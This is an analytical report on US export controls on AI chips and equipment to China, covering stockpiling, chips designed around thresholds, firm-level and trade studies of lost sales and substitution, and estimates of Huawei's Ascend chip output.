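A hypothetical Chinese company uses 10,000 imported memory chips a month. It expects a restriction, so it buys 30,000 a month for three months and stores the 60,000 it doesn't use. The rule then limits its imports to 4,000 a month. To keep using 10,000, the company takes 6,000 a month from storage, so the stock lasts 10 months.

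| Period | Bought per month | Used per month | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Three months before the rule | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Ten months after the rule | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Later | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The company's production shows no effect for ten months, then suddenly drops by 60%. Sales figures are also misleading. The company buys 102,000 chips in the three months before the rule and the three months after it, compared with 60,000 in a normal half-year, so the rule seems to have increased sales. A year after the buying spree, the seller reports a fall of 87% because it compares a quarter with sales of 12,000 to one with sales of 90,000, although the lasting loss is only 60%.

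### AI chips before the 2022 and 2023 rules

BIS issued its main chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the comment period ended. GAO reports that BIS did this partly to prevent stockpiling of AI chips. US agencies often publish a proposed rule and collect comments before issuing a final version, which can give foreign buyers months of warning about what they will lose access to.

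The disadvantage of issuing rules without notice is that companies cannot point out mistakes until the rules apply to them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed a licence requirement that it had accidentally imposed a year earlier on some computer technology for every country except Canada. It also replaced its original measure of chip speed, which it agreed was ambiguous. It allowed 30 days before most of the October 2023 changes took effect, accepting that notice helps companies comply.

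BIS's explanation suggests that it feared stockpiling, but it did not say how many chips Chinese companies had bought early. CSIS says Huawei had already built up several years' supply of US chips before the United States closed gaps in earlier restrictions. Chinese companies also had a strong reason to buy early in 2023, because they could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 and the US government had indicated that it would update the controls every year. But a rise in Chinese purchases that year would not by itself show stockpiling, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had increased demand for AI chips worldwide.

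### Chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024

For chipmaking equipment, company accounts are better evidence. CSIS found that revenue at the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected tighter controls. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern began years before the 2022 rules, and China was also building many factories for older types of chips.

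The change was especially sharp at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China accounted for about 8% of its sales in the first quarter of 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg, and 29% for the full year, according to TechNode (2024). In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for a record 49% of its lithography system sales, according to South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up*.

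The Dutch government was also tightening its controls over the same period. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two advanced models. In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir described the surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands as a "buying spree" before the restrictions took effect.

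ASML's explanation was that it was filling old orders. In early 2023, Chinese customers made up 8% of its sales but about 20% of its order backlog. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said ASML had met well under half of Chinese demand over the previous two years, according to the Dutch-language trade publication Computable. ASML's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) adds that some customers postponed deliveries in 2023, so the company could send those machines to others it had been unable to supply. Innovation Origins reported that, according to ASML, the machines it sold to China in late 2023 had been ordered in 2022.

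The backlog probably explains a large part of the increase in 2023. But filling all orders at the same rate would have raised China's share only to about 20%, so the higher shares must reflect delays by other customers, new Chinese orders or both. The order dates don't rule out stockpiling, because a Chinese company ordering in 2022 had good reason to expect more restrictions. The United States had reportedly persuaded the Dutch government to stop a sale of ASML's most advanced type of machine to SMIC in 2019.

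The rules may also have created demand for equipment that companies intended to use straight away. Wennink said the US rules first led Chinese chipmakers to invest in capacity for slightly less advanced chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023*.

The best evidence of stockpiling is executives' statements about unused equipment. In July 2024 the heads of the equipment makers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less because they were still trying to "digest" earlier purchases. The next month a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS concludes that many machines were still waiting to be installed but does not estimate how many, so it is unclear how much of the surge was stockpiling.

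Differences between countries' rules gave buyers extra time. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Japan and the Netherlands often match US controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies can use that time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, but BIS left it off.

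Stockpiled machines also differ from stockpiled chips because a machine can keep producing for years after it is installed. The formula above works for spare parts but would greatly understate how long a stock of machines remains useful.

### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. They add that officials and the media had signalled the controls for months beforehand.

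Ordinary growth could not explain 7 million memory stacks in a month. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 chips. The same study projected that Huawei would ship 653,000 of these chips in all of 2025.

The estimate comes from one firm, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Making 653,000 chips a year takes about 5.2 million stacks, so 13 million would last two and a half years. Yet the study forecast that Huawei would run short by the end of 2025. Huawei's use of HBM in 2024, demand from other Chinese chips and production waste could explain the difference only if they added up to nearly 8 million stacks.

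Other evidence suggests that Huawei had a stockpile but gives less indication of its size. TrendForce cites a separate CSIS report in which industry sources said Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year's production. CSIS thought much of this memory might have come from Samsung before the controls, possibly through shell companies. A year's production would need far fewer than 13 million stacks unless Huawei planned to make many more chips. Notebookcheck reports that the 910C contains processor dies from TSMC and older Korean memory. Huawei was therefore using stockpiled parts, but examining a finished chip can't show how many are left.

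SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of US controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so this stock would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the figure of 1.5 million that Huizenga gave in Congress. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months.

How long the stockpiled memory lasts also depends on how much HBM China produces itself. SemiAnalysis expected China's 2026 production to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that it would be enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100.

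### The H20 before April 2025

Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips by the time the US government restricted them in April 2025. Together, these chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

Sales of the H20 were growing fast when the restriction came. Nvidia (2025) reports that the government told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. It had already sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that began in late January. Morningstar's *Nvidia Earnings* puts lost sales at $2.5 billion in that quarter and $8 billion in the next. Without the restriction, Nvidia would therefore have sold about $7.1 billion worth in the quarter that began in January. Epoch's total leaves about $13.4 billion for all earlier sales. If those were spread over three or four quarters, they averaged between $3.4 billion and $4.5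 billion a quarter.

Sales were speeding up, but this is weak evidence of stockpiling. Chinese demand for chips to run AI models was growing quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the H20's fast memory made it well suited to this work. Demand would collapse after a burst of early buying, and the $8 billion figure for the next quarter suggests that no collapse was coming, although some of those orders could also have been for storage. Unlike Samsung's customers in December 2024, H20 buyers had no announced period in which to rush through purchases, and an investor told Fortune (2025) that even Nvidia was "a little blindsided".

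### Designing chips to fit the rules

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the October 2022 rule, and later the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips were high enough, so Nvidia could comply by reducing either one. Nvidia slowed the links between chips and kept the main arithmetic speeds the same. On BIS's later measure, total processing performance (TPP), the A800 scores 4,992, the same as the A100, and the H800 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100.

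Training a large model on thousands of chips takes longer when the links between them are slower, because the chips spend more time waiting for data. But each chip can still do as many calculations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule were "nearly comparable" to restricted ones for training AI models.

In October 2023 BIS therefore stopped using link speed as a test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is now restricted however slow its links are, so the rule covers both the A800 and the H800. BIS also added the performance density test, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. If a company divided an H100-type processor into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about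 19, far above the limit of 5.92, and the chip would be restricted.

The H20 shows how close to a published threshold a company can design a chip. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which it would have entered BIS's second class of controlled chips.

Staying below the limit required a much larger cut in performance this time. The H800 had kept essentially all of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), while the H20 lost 85% of it. Epoch's figure of 220,000 H100 equivalents corresponds to roughly 1.5 million H20s, at about $12,000 each. Chinese buyers therefore paid around $80,000 for the arithmetic speed of one H100, far more than an H100 cost. They could not legally buy H100s, and they were also paying for the H20's fast memory.

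Designing a chip for one restricted market is also risky for the seller. When the government restricted the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had agreed to buy. It had expected a $5.5 billion charge but reused about $1 billion of materials, according to Fortune (2025). Matthew Bryson, an analyst quoted in the article, said customers outside China would all choose a better chip, and selling the H20 cheaply could reduce sales of Nvidia's other chips. Nvidia did sell some H20s outside China the next quarter, Fortune (2025) reported in August.

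The government restricted the H20 by notifying Nvidia directly, without first publishing a new threshold. Such a notice gives buyers little time to stockpile, but it binds only the companies that receive it.

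## What do studies of firms and trade show about lost sales and replacement suppliers?

Nvidia could estimate the H20 sales it lost because it knew what its customers had ordered. Few companies publish such figures, so outside researchers compare companies affected by a rule with similar companies that were not. They have found that American suppliers lost sales and Chinese companies on the Entity List shrank. They know much less about how good the replacement suppliers were. Most of this research covers all industries or all kinds of chips, so it is only indirect evidence about AI chips.

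### How researchers estimate the effect of a rule

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much something changed in an affected group and subtract the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period:

estimated effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before)

Suppose BIS lists a Chinese customer of an American supplier, and the supplier's yearly sales fall from $100 million to $95 million. Sales at a similar supplier with no listed customers rise from $100 million to $110 million. The estimated effect of the listing is −$5 million − $10 million = −$15 million, three times the actual fall in the first supplier's sales.

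This estimate is right only if the two suppliers would have grown equally fast without the listing. Researchers can check whether the two grew at the same rate before it, but something else, such as a boom in demand for AI, may affect only one of them just as the rule begins. The rule can also change the comparison supplier's sales. If that supplier took over $5 million of the other's business, it would have reached only $105 million without the listing, and the other's true loss is $10 million, not $15 million.

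BIS does not list companies at random either. The estimate will understate the harm if the listed companies were growing unusually fast, because they would have outgrown the comparison group anyway, and will overstate the harm if foreign customers were already leaving them.

### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in February 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of military end users. They identified suppliers and customers using FactSet Revere, a commercial database compiled from company filings, websites, press releases and news reports. They compared these companies with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to a listed customer. The table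 gives the estimated changes over the three years after a listing.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers | up 77% to 101% |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | up 45% to 75% |
| New Chinese customers | down 38% to 41% |
| Total customers | down about 13% |
| American customers | no clear change |
| Share of customers in the EU or in allied Asian economies | no clear change |
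| Revenue | down about 8% |
| Employees | down about 7% |

The paper's text gives the fall in new Chinese customers as 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply the smaller figures in the table. The larger figures seem to come from converting the coefficients to percentages with the sign reversed. The underlying numbers are also small. The average affected supplier had 62 customers, and each year it gained about 1.2 Chinese customers and ended relationships with about 0.6.

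The second row of the table is evidence of over-compliance, which means giving up sales that the rules allow. Crosignani and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. A supplier may fear that an unlisted customer will pass its products to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable. It may also expect BIS to list more of its customers soon. Thorough checks on a Chinese buyer can cost more than a small order is worth, so dropping the customer can make sense even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

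Some of the relationships that seem to have ended may have continued without being disclosed. FactSet Revere depends on disclosure, and Köse and colleagues' comparison of supplier data suggested that such sources miss many links. After a listing, an American company has a reason to stop mentioning its Chinese customers, and the database may then record a relationship as over. Missing disclosure can't be the whole explanation, because the fall in revenue comes from company accounts, which include sales whether or not the customer is named.

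The suppliers also did not gain customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries within three years. Customer counts do not show whether existing customers bought more, but the fall in revenue suggests that any such increase was too small to make up for the lost sales.

In the 20 trading days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% relative to what general market movements would have predicted. This is about $857 million per supplier, or roughly $130 billion for all 156 suppliers with share price data. The paper's summary statistics imply a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which would put the total between $65 billion and $200 billion. The true range is probably wider, because many suppliers' shares were reacting to the same announcements and so were not independent cases. Results also varied a lot, and in a quarter of cases the supplier's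 shares did at least 2.4% better than predicted.

The $130 billion is the fall in the companies' market value across export-control listings from 2010 to 2022, not a measure of lost sales. It also isn't specific to AI chips, since most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. The main AI chip rules restrict products rather than named customers, so a chip company can lose Chinese sales without any of its customers being listed.

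The estimates of effects on revenue and employment may exaggerate the harm. They leave out 17 of the 156 cases because a later listing of the customer hurt the supplier's share price more than the first did. The researchers report that including these cases gives similar but noisier results.

An average also doesn't show that suppliers had a choice. Bai and Li (2026) studied 545 companies (Huawei's suppliers and similar firms) from 2015 to 2023. The restrictions on Huawei were partial, so suppliers could stay or leave, and other companies could start supplying it. Suppliers with better alternatives were more likely to leave, and companies with more financial flexibility were more likely to start. The losses of companies that chose to leave are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if BIS forced every supplier out.

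Analysts also disagree about how much lost sales matter. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed paper, accepts that American companies lose sales because of controls but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is that a foreign company makes the sale instead, because the American company loses the revenue and China still gets the technology.

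### How listed Chinese companies replaced suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues also found that, after a listing, Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers than the comparison group did, and formed 49% to 60% more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not clearly change, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by at least a quarter. A company with 15 suppliers, six of them Chinese and five American, would end up with about two more Chinese suppliers and one fewer American.

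The evidence here is thinner than for the American suppliers. It comes from only 211 yearly observations of listed companies, and the researchers did not match them with unlisted companies in the same industry. China was also encouraging its chip industry to buy domestic products, and YMTC was replacing American technology before it faced significant US controls. If listed companies were concentrated in industries that received such encouragement, the method would attribute some of the encouragement's effect to the listings.

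The researchers also infer that listed companies bought more from suppliers in third countries. Revenue at existing suppliers in allied economies, such as the EU, Japan and Taiwan, rose 14% to 17% relative to similar companies. Across all non-American suppliers, the increase was only 3% to 5% and hard to distinguish from zero. These figures are the suppliers' total revenue, not their sales to listed companies, so some of the increase may have come from other customers.

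### What happened to listed companies' own sales

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being put on the Entity List had a very large effect on a Chinese company's sales. The effect would be expected to be small if replacement suppliers were as good as the American ones. The three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used company accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database, to compare listed companies with companies in the same set of industries that BIS had not listed, or had not listed yet. They gave more weight to unlisted companies that had resembled the listed ones before the listing.

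| Measure | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Short-term debts and other current liabilities | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, and two measures of ability to pay debts | no clear effect |

The estimated loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year after listing to 82% in the fifth. Stockpiled parts may have delayed some of the loss. But only companies that BIS listed before 2020 had accounts for all five years, so the two estimates cover different groups of companies.

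Albertson and colleagues suggest three reasons why restricting what a listed company can buy could more than halve its sales. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid it as too risky, or it may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. The accounts don't show which of these happened.

The sample is a small and unusual part of the Entity List. The researchers started with 1,227 listed Chinese organisations, found some financial data for 660, and had enough data to use 149, or 12% of the original group. Companies in the sample had an average of about 640 employees before they were listed. The spread around this average is too small for the sample to include a company of Huawei's size, unless the researchers capped the largest figures. The results are therefore mainly about medium-sized companies.

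The solvency finding is weaker than it sounds because the sample included only companies that published at least three years of accounts after being listed. This left out any company that went bankrupt soon after listing. The researchers say they cannot tell whether a company that disappears from Orbis has closed or just stopped reporting. The profit result may also leave out companies that made losses, because the researchers used logarithms and a loss has no logarithm.

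A company may also seem to have shrunk because it moved business elsewhere. Suppose a listed company with $100 million in sales transfers $40 million of its contracts to a new affiliate under another name. Orbis would record a 40% fall in the listed company's revenue even though its owners had lost nothing. Huawei's sale of Honor also took part of a business out of a listed group, although Huawei gave up ownership. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot systematically follow business into new affiliates.

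This problem gets worse if BIS does not keep the list up to date. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reported that BIS stopped adding entities after October 2025, although Chinese purchasing networks keep moving to new intermediaries. BIS has since added Megaspeed to the list.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The New York Fed researchers found that listed companies replaced their American suppliers, while the MITRE researchers found that listed companies lost more than half their revenue. Both findings can be true because a count of suppliers does not measure the quality, price or quantity of what they supply.

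A listed company that makes network equipment around one American chip might respond to an export restriction by switching to a Chinese chip that runs at half the speed. If its customers then bought half as many machines, FactSet Revere would record one supplier lost and one gained, and Orbis would record a 50% fall in revenue. Both databases would be correct, but the supplier count would not show that the company had escaped the restriction.

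The findings are also compatible with a much less successful policy. The two databases could show the same results if the company found a good replacement and moved most of its sales to an unlisted affiliate. The employment figures don't show which happened. Revenue fell by more than employment, as usually happens when a company keeps its staff because it hopes a slump will be temporary. But revenue would also fall by more than employment if the company sent invoices from a new affiliate while its staff stayed where they were.

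Differences between the samples could also explain some of the gap. The supplier study included companies on the less restrictive Unverified List, and it covered only companies whose suppliers appeared in public sources. Those companies are probably larger and better known than most in the MITRE sample, and larger companies have more money to spend on new suppliers and product redesigns.

The large fall in revenue is good evidence that being listed hurts the listed business, but weaker evidence that China's total production fell, because unlisted rivals may have taken the customers. If they did, the listings also made the comparison group grow, which would make the estimated loss too large. To find out, researchers would need accounts for whole corporate groups, including new affiliates, and records of what the companies bought.

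### What trade statistics add

Unlike supplier counts, trade statistics measure the value of goods, and they can be used to study rules that apply to a product regardless of who buys it. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines four such US rules, from June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It excludes Entity List restrictions. The data cover monthly exports from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies in 32 customs categories for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment, from January 2017 to August 2024.

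The study used a triple difference. It compared the change in exports of restricted products to China with the change in exports of unrestricted products to China, then subtracted the same difference for exports to the rest of the world. This removes the effects of a worldwide fall in demand for a product and of a general fall in trade with China.

| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
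|---|---|---|
| United States | no clear change | −22% (weak evidence) |
| EU | +139% | no clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak evidence) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| South Korea | no clear change | no clear change |
| Malaysia | no clear change | no clear change |

All the non-American exporters together increased their equipment exports to China by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the rules. Chip exports showed no clear change on average, but they were about 16% higher in the month a rule took effect and about 36% lower ten months later.

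The 22% fall in American chip exports does not measure how many AI chips China lost, because the customs categories include ordinary chips and Nvidia's lost sales would appear mainly in other countries' exports. Taiwan's 26% fall is probably closer to what happened to AI chips, but it covers the same broad categories. Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's decline to its close ties with the American chip industry and to the foreign direct product rule.

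To give a sense of scale, the researchers converted their estimates into an equivalent export tax:

equivalent tax = percentage fall in exports ÷ percentage fall caused by a 1% tax

The study assumes that a 1% tax would reduce exports by 5%, so a 21.6% fall is equivalent to a tax of about 4.3%. That is a fair description of the whole category but misleading for a restricted chip, because a company refused a licence for an H100 cannot lawfully buy one at any price.

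European and Japanese equipment exports rose, but the researchers found no significant fall in American exports. American exports should have fallen if Chinese chipmakers had simply switched to European and Japanese machines, so the results are not clear evidence that foreign suppliers replaced American ones. Chinese companies seem to have bought more equipment overall, and most of the increase went to suppliers outside the United States.

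Fear of future restrictions probably explains part of the increase. The estimated effect on equipment was 28% for the October 2022 rule and 74% for the November 2023 rule, when the Netherlands and Japan were already introducing their own controls. The EU figure also includes machines from ASML's backlog of Chinese orders. Machines bought for these reasons do not necessarily replace American ones. A chip factory needs lithography machines, etching machines and inspection tools, which all do different jobs.

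Chinese industrial policy is another possible explanation. The triple difference removes the effect of a general rise in Chinese demand, but not of a rise in demand for the restricted machines in particular. Allowing for changes in Chinese demand for each broader family of products lowered the estimated increase in equipment exports from 66% to 37%. The lower estimate is still statistically significant, so the evidence supports a real increase, but its size depends heavily on assumptions about Chinese demand.

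The country of export can also be misleading, because it isn't always where the machine's maker is based. Applied Materials, for example, sent machines to SMIC from South Korea. If American companies shipped more from their foreign factories, some of the apparent gain for other countries would be sales by American companies.

The researchers also looked for signs that goods were reaching China by another route. American exports of restricted products to South-East Asia did not clearly change, but other countries' exports of restricted equipment to the region rose by 21% to 36%, depending on the comparison. These machines could have gone on to China or into new factories in South-East Asia, and the researchers caution against treating the increase as evidence of violations.

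More detailed American data could reduce this uncertainty. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, uses records of individual exports that include their export-control classification. It finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. However, its estimates of how controls affect exporters come from the 2014 restrictions on Russia, which was a far smaller market for American technology than China is.

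### Did losing foreign suppliers lead to more innovation?

A company that cannot buy a product may try to invent a replacement. The most detailed evidence comes from a much older rule on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's 2006 draft covered 77 customs categories. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 and imposed the rule on the other 59 in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. This is a better comparison than most because BIS had seriously considered restricting both groups of products.

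In the customs records, affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, while their total imports of those products fell by 55.4%. Suppliers in other countries therefore replaced some of the lost American goods, but far from all of them. The records cover only imports, so they leave out any products the companies bought from Chinese suppliers.

Affected companies then did more research than the comparison group. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65% and those on other subjects by 42%, so the companies were not only trying to copy what they had lost. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related patent applications rose by 361%, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per supplier per year.

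These results are less certain than they first appear. BIS dropped the 18 categories partly because they had less military value or were easier to buy from other countries, so the companies that imported them may have had different prospects anyway. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar one, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. They also identified the Chinese suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, when suppliers that had innovated successfully were more likely to still be selling to these customers.

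The companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group, even though their patenting rose. A patent application does not show that a company could make a working replacement at a reasonable cost. It would be a mistake to apply the 41% figure to AI chips, because the rule covered many kinds of goods, including some electronics, and the data end in 2013.

Research on the Entity List is more divided. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) matched listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022. Listing did not increase R&D spending, either in total or relative to company size, and the listed companies' total assets fell. The MITRE researchers cite several other studies that found increases in R&D or patents after a listing. Some of these measure R&D as a share of sales, which rises when sales fall even if R&D spending stays the same. A 58% fall in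 sales would more than double that share.

The results may differ partly because the 2007 rule and the Entity List affect companies differently. The 2007 rule cut off certain imports but left companies' sales almost intact, so they still had money to spend on research. A listing restricts nearly all of a company's purchases that are subject to US rules and, if the MITRE estimates are roughly right, also removes much of its revenue. A listed company may have a stronger reason to innovate but less money to do it with, unless the Chinese government replaces the lost revenue.

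Losing sales in China could leave American and allied chip companies with less money for research. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, covers the 30 companies in a leading chip share index in September 2024. Schumacher used the companies' statements to investors to decide which of them the controls had affected, then compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after.

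| Controls | Measure | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | R&D spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| AI chip and equipment rules, October 2022 | R&D spending | +68% | +27% |

Patent figures showing the effect of the 2022 rules were not yet available because patent offices take about 18 months to publish applications. Schumacher found no managers who told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

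The 2022 comparison is one of the few in this research that directly concern AI chips, and it rules out a collapse in research at the affected companies. But it can't show that the controls did no harm. Subtracting one group's growth from the other's would suggest that the rules raised growth in R&D spending by 41 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Schumacher gives the AI boom as a possible explanation, since it began soon after the rules and the affected companies were largely the ones selling the chips and machines it required. Choosing companies from a 2024 index also favours those that had done well by then.

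The CSIS result is compatible with the New York Fed paper, which found lower revenue and employment across many industries but did not measure R&D. That paper also found no clear fall in spending on buildings and equipment, so companies may have protected long-term investment while cutting jobs. Nvidia and its suppliers might have spent even more on research if they had kept all their Chinese customers. But demand for AI chips was growing so fast elsewhere that they may have been short of chips and engineers rather than money.

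## How far can Chinese-made chips and better software replace imports?

Chinese companies have already replaced much of what Nvidia used to sell in China, measured by number of chips. But their best chips are far weaker than Nvidia's current ones, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the Chinese chips. Better software helps Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have, but American developers can use most of the same techniques.

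### How analysts estimate output

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, does not publish how many it makes. Analysts start with the processor dies, which SMIC manufactures on round silicon wafers:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. A finished chip also needs HBM, and some chips fail when the parts are joined together, so:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

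Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips are about a fifth the size of a 910C die, so with the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, or 14 per wafer. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 143 of these fit on a wafer, and about 50 (35%) would work. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason.

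On these assumptions, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 1.7 million 910Cs a year, or 6 million 950s. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips use some of this capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a lower range for 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 wafers, even though it covers a wider class of chips. Even so, SMIC could probably make more dies than Huawei has memory for.

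Some of the inputs are much better known than others:

| Input | Where the figure comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dies and HBM stacks per chip | Huawei's specifications and teardowns | Published or measured |
| Wafer capacity at SMIC and at CXMT, the memory maker | Industry analysts | Inferred |
| HBM left in Huawei's stockpile | Estimated purchases minus estimated use | Inferred |
| Yields at SMIC and CXMT | Anonymous sources and analysts' models | Partly guessed |
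| Smuggled HBM | Unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors, converted at $15 per gigabyte | Mostly guessed |
| Packaging yield, and Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | Analysts' assumptions | Guessed |

A calculation from early 2026 shows how much depends on the memory. Suppose Huawei has 7 million stacks of HBM, each 910C needs eight, and 70% of chips survive packaging:

7,000,000 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 612,500 chips

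This is close to the 590,000 that one forecast gave at the time. With half as many stacks, the estimate falls to about 306,000. Raising the packaging yield to 80%, the figure Epoch uses, increases it only to 700,000. Within any plausible range, the estimate therefore depends more on the number of stacks than on the packaging yield, and no company has published the number of stacks.

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output also depend on timing. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions reduce Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

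### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that it would make only 200,000, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Epoch puts the total at 800,000. Lutnick's figure was too low for the number Huawei could sell, because the market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of 2025 alone. It may have been closer to the number made entirely in China, since many of Huawei's 910C chips contained dies from TSMC.

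*Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend range. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. The plan included dies already in stock, so its figures are not a forecast of new production.

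Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that was smuggled in. The figure for the 950PR, which makes up half of the estimate, is Huawei's own target as reported in the press.

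Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year are consistent with a full-year total of 1.5 million chips but do not confirm it. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips from January to June, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. That is possible because it expected to ship the 950PR at full scale only from mid-year and the 950DT from the fourth quarter.

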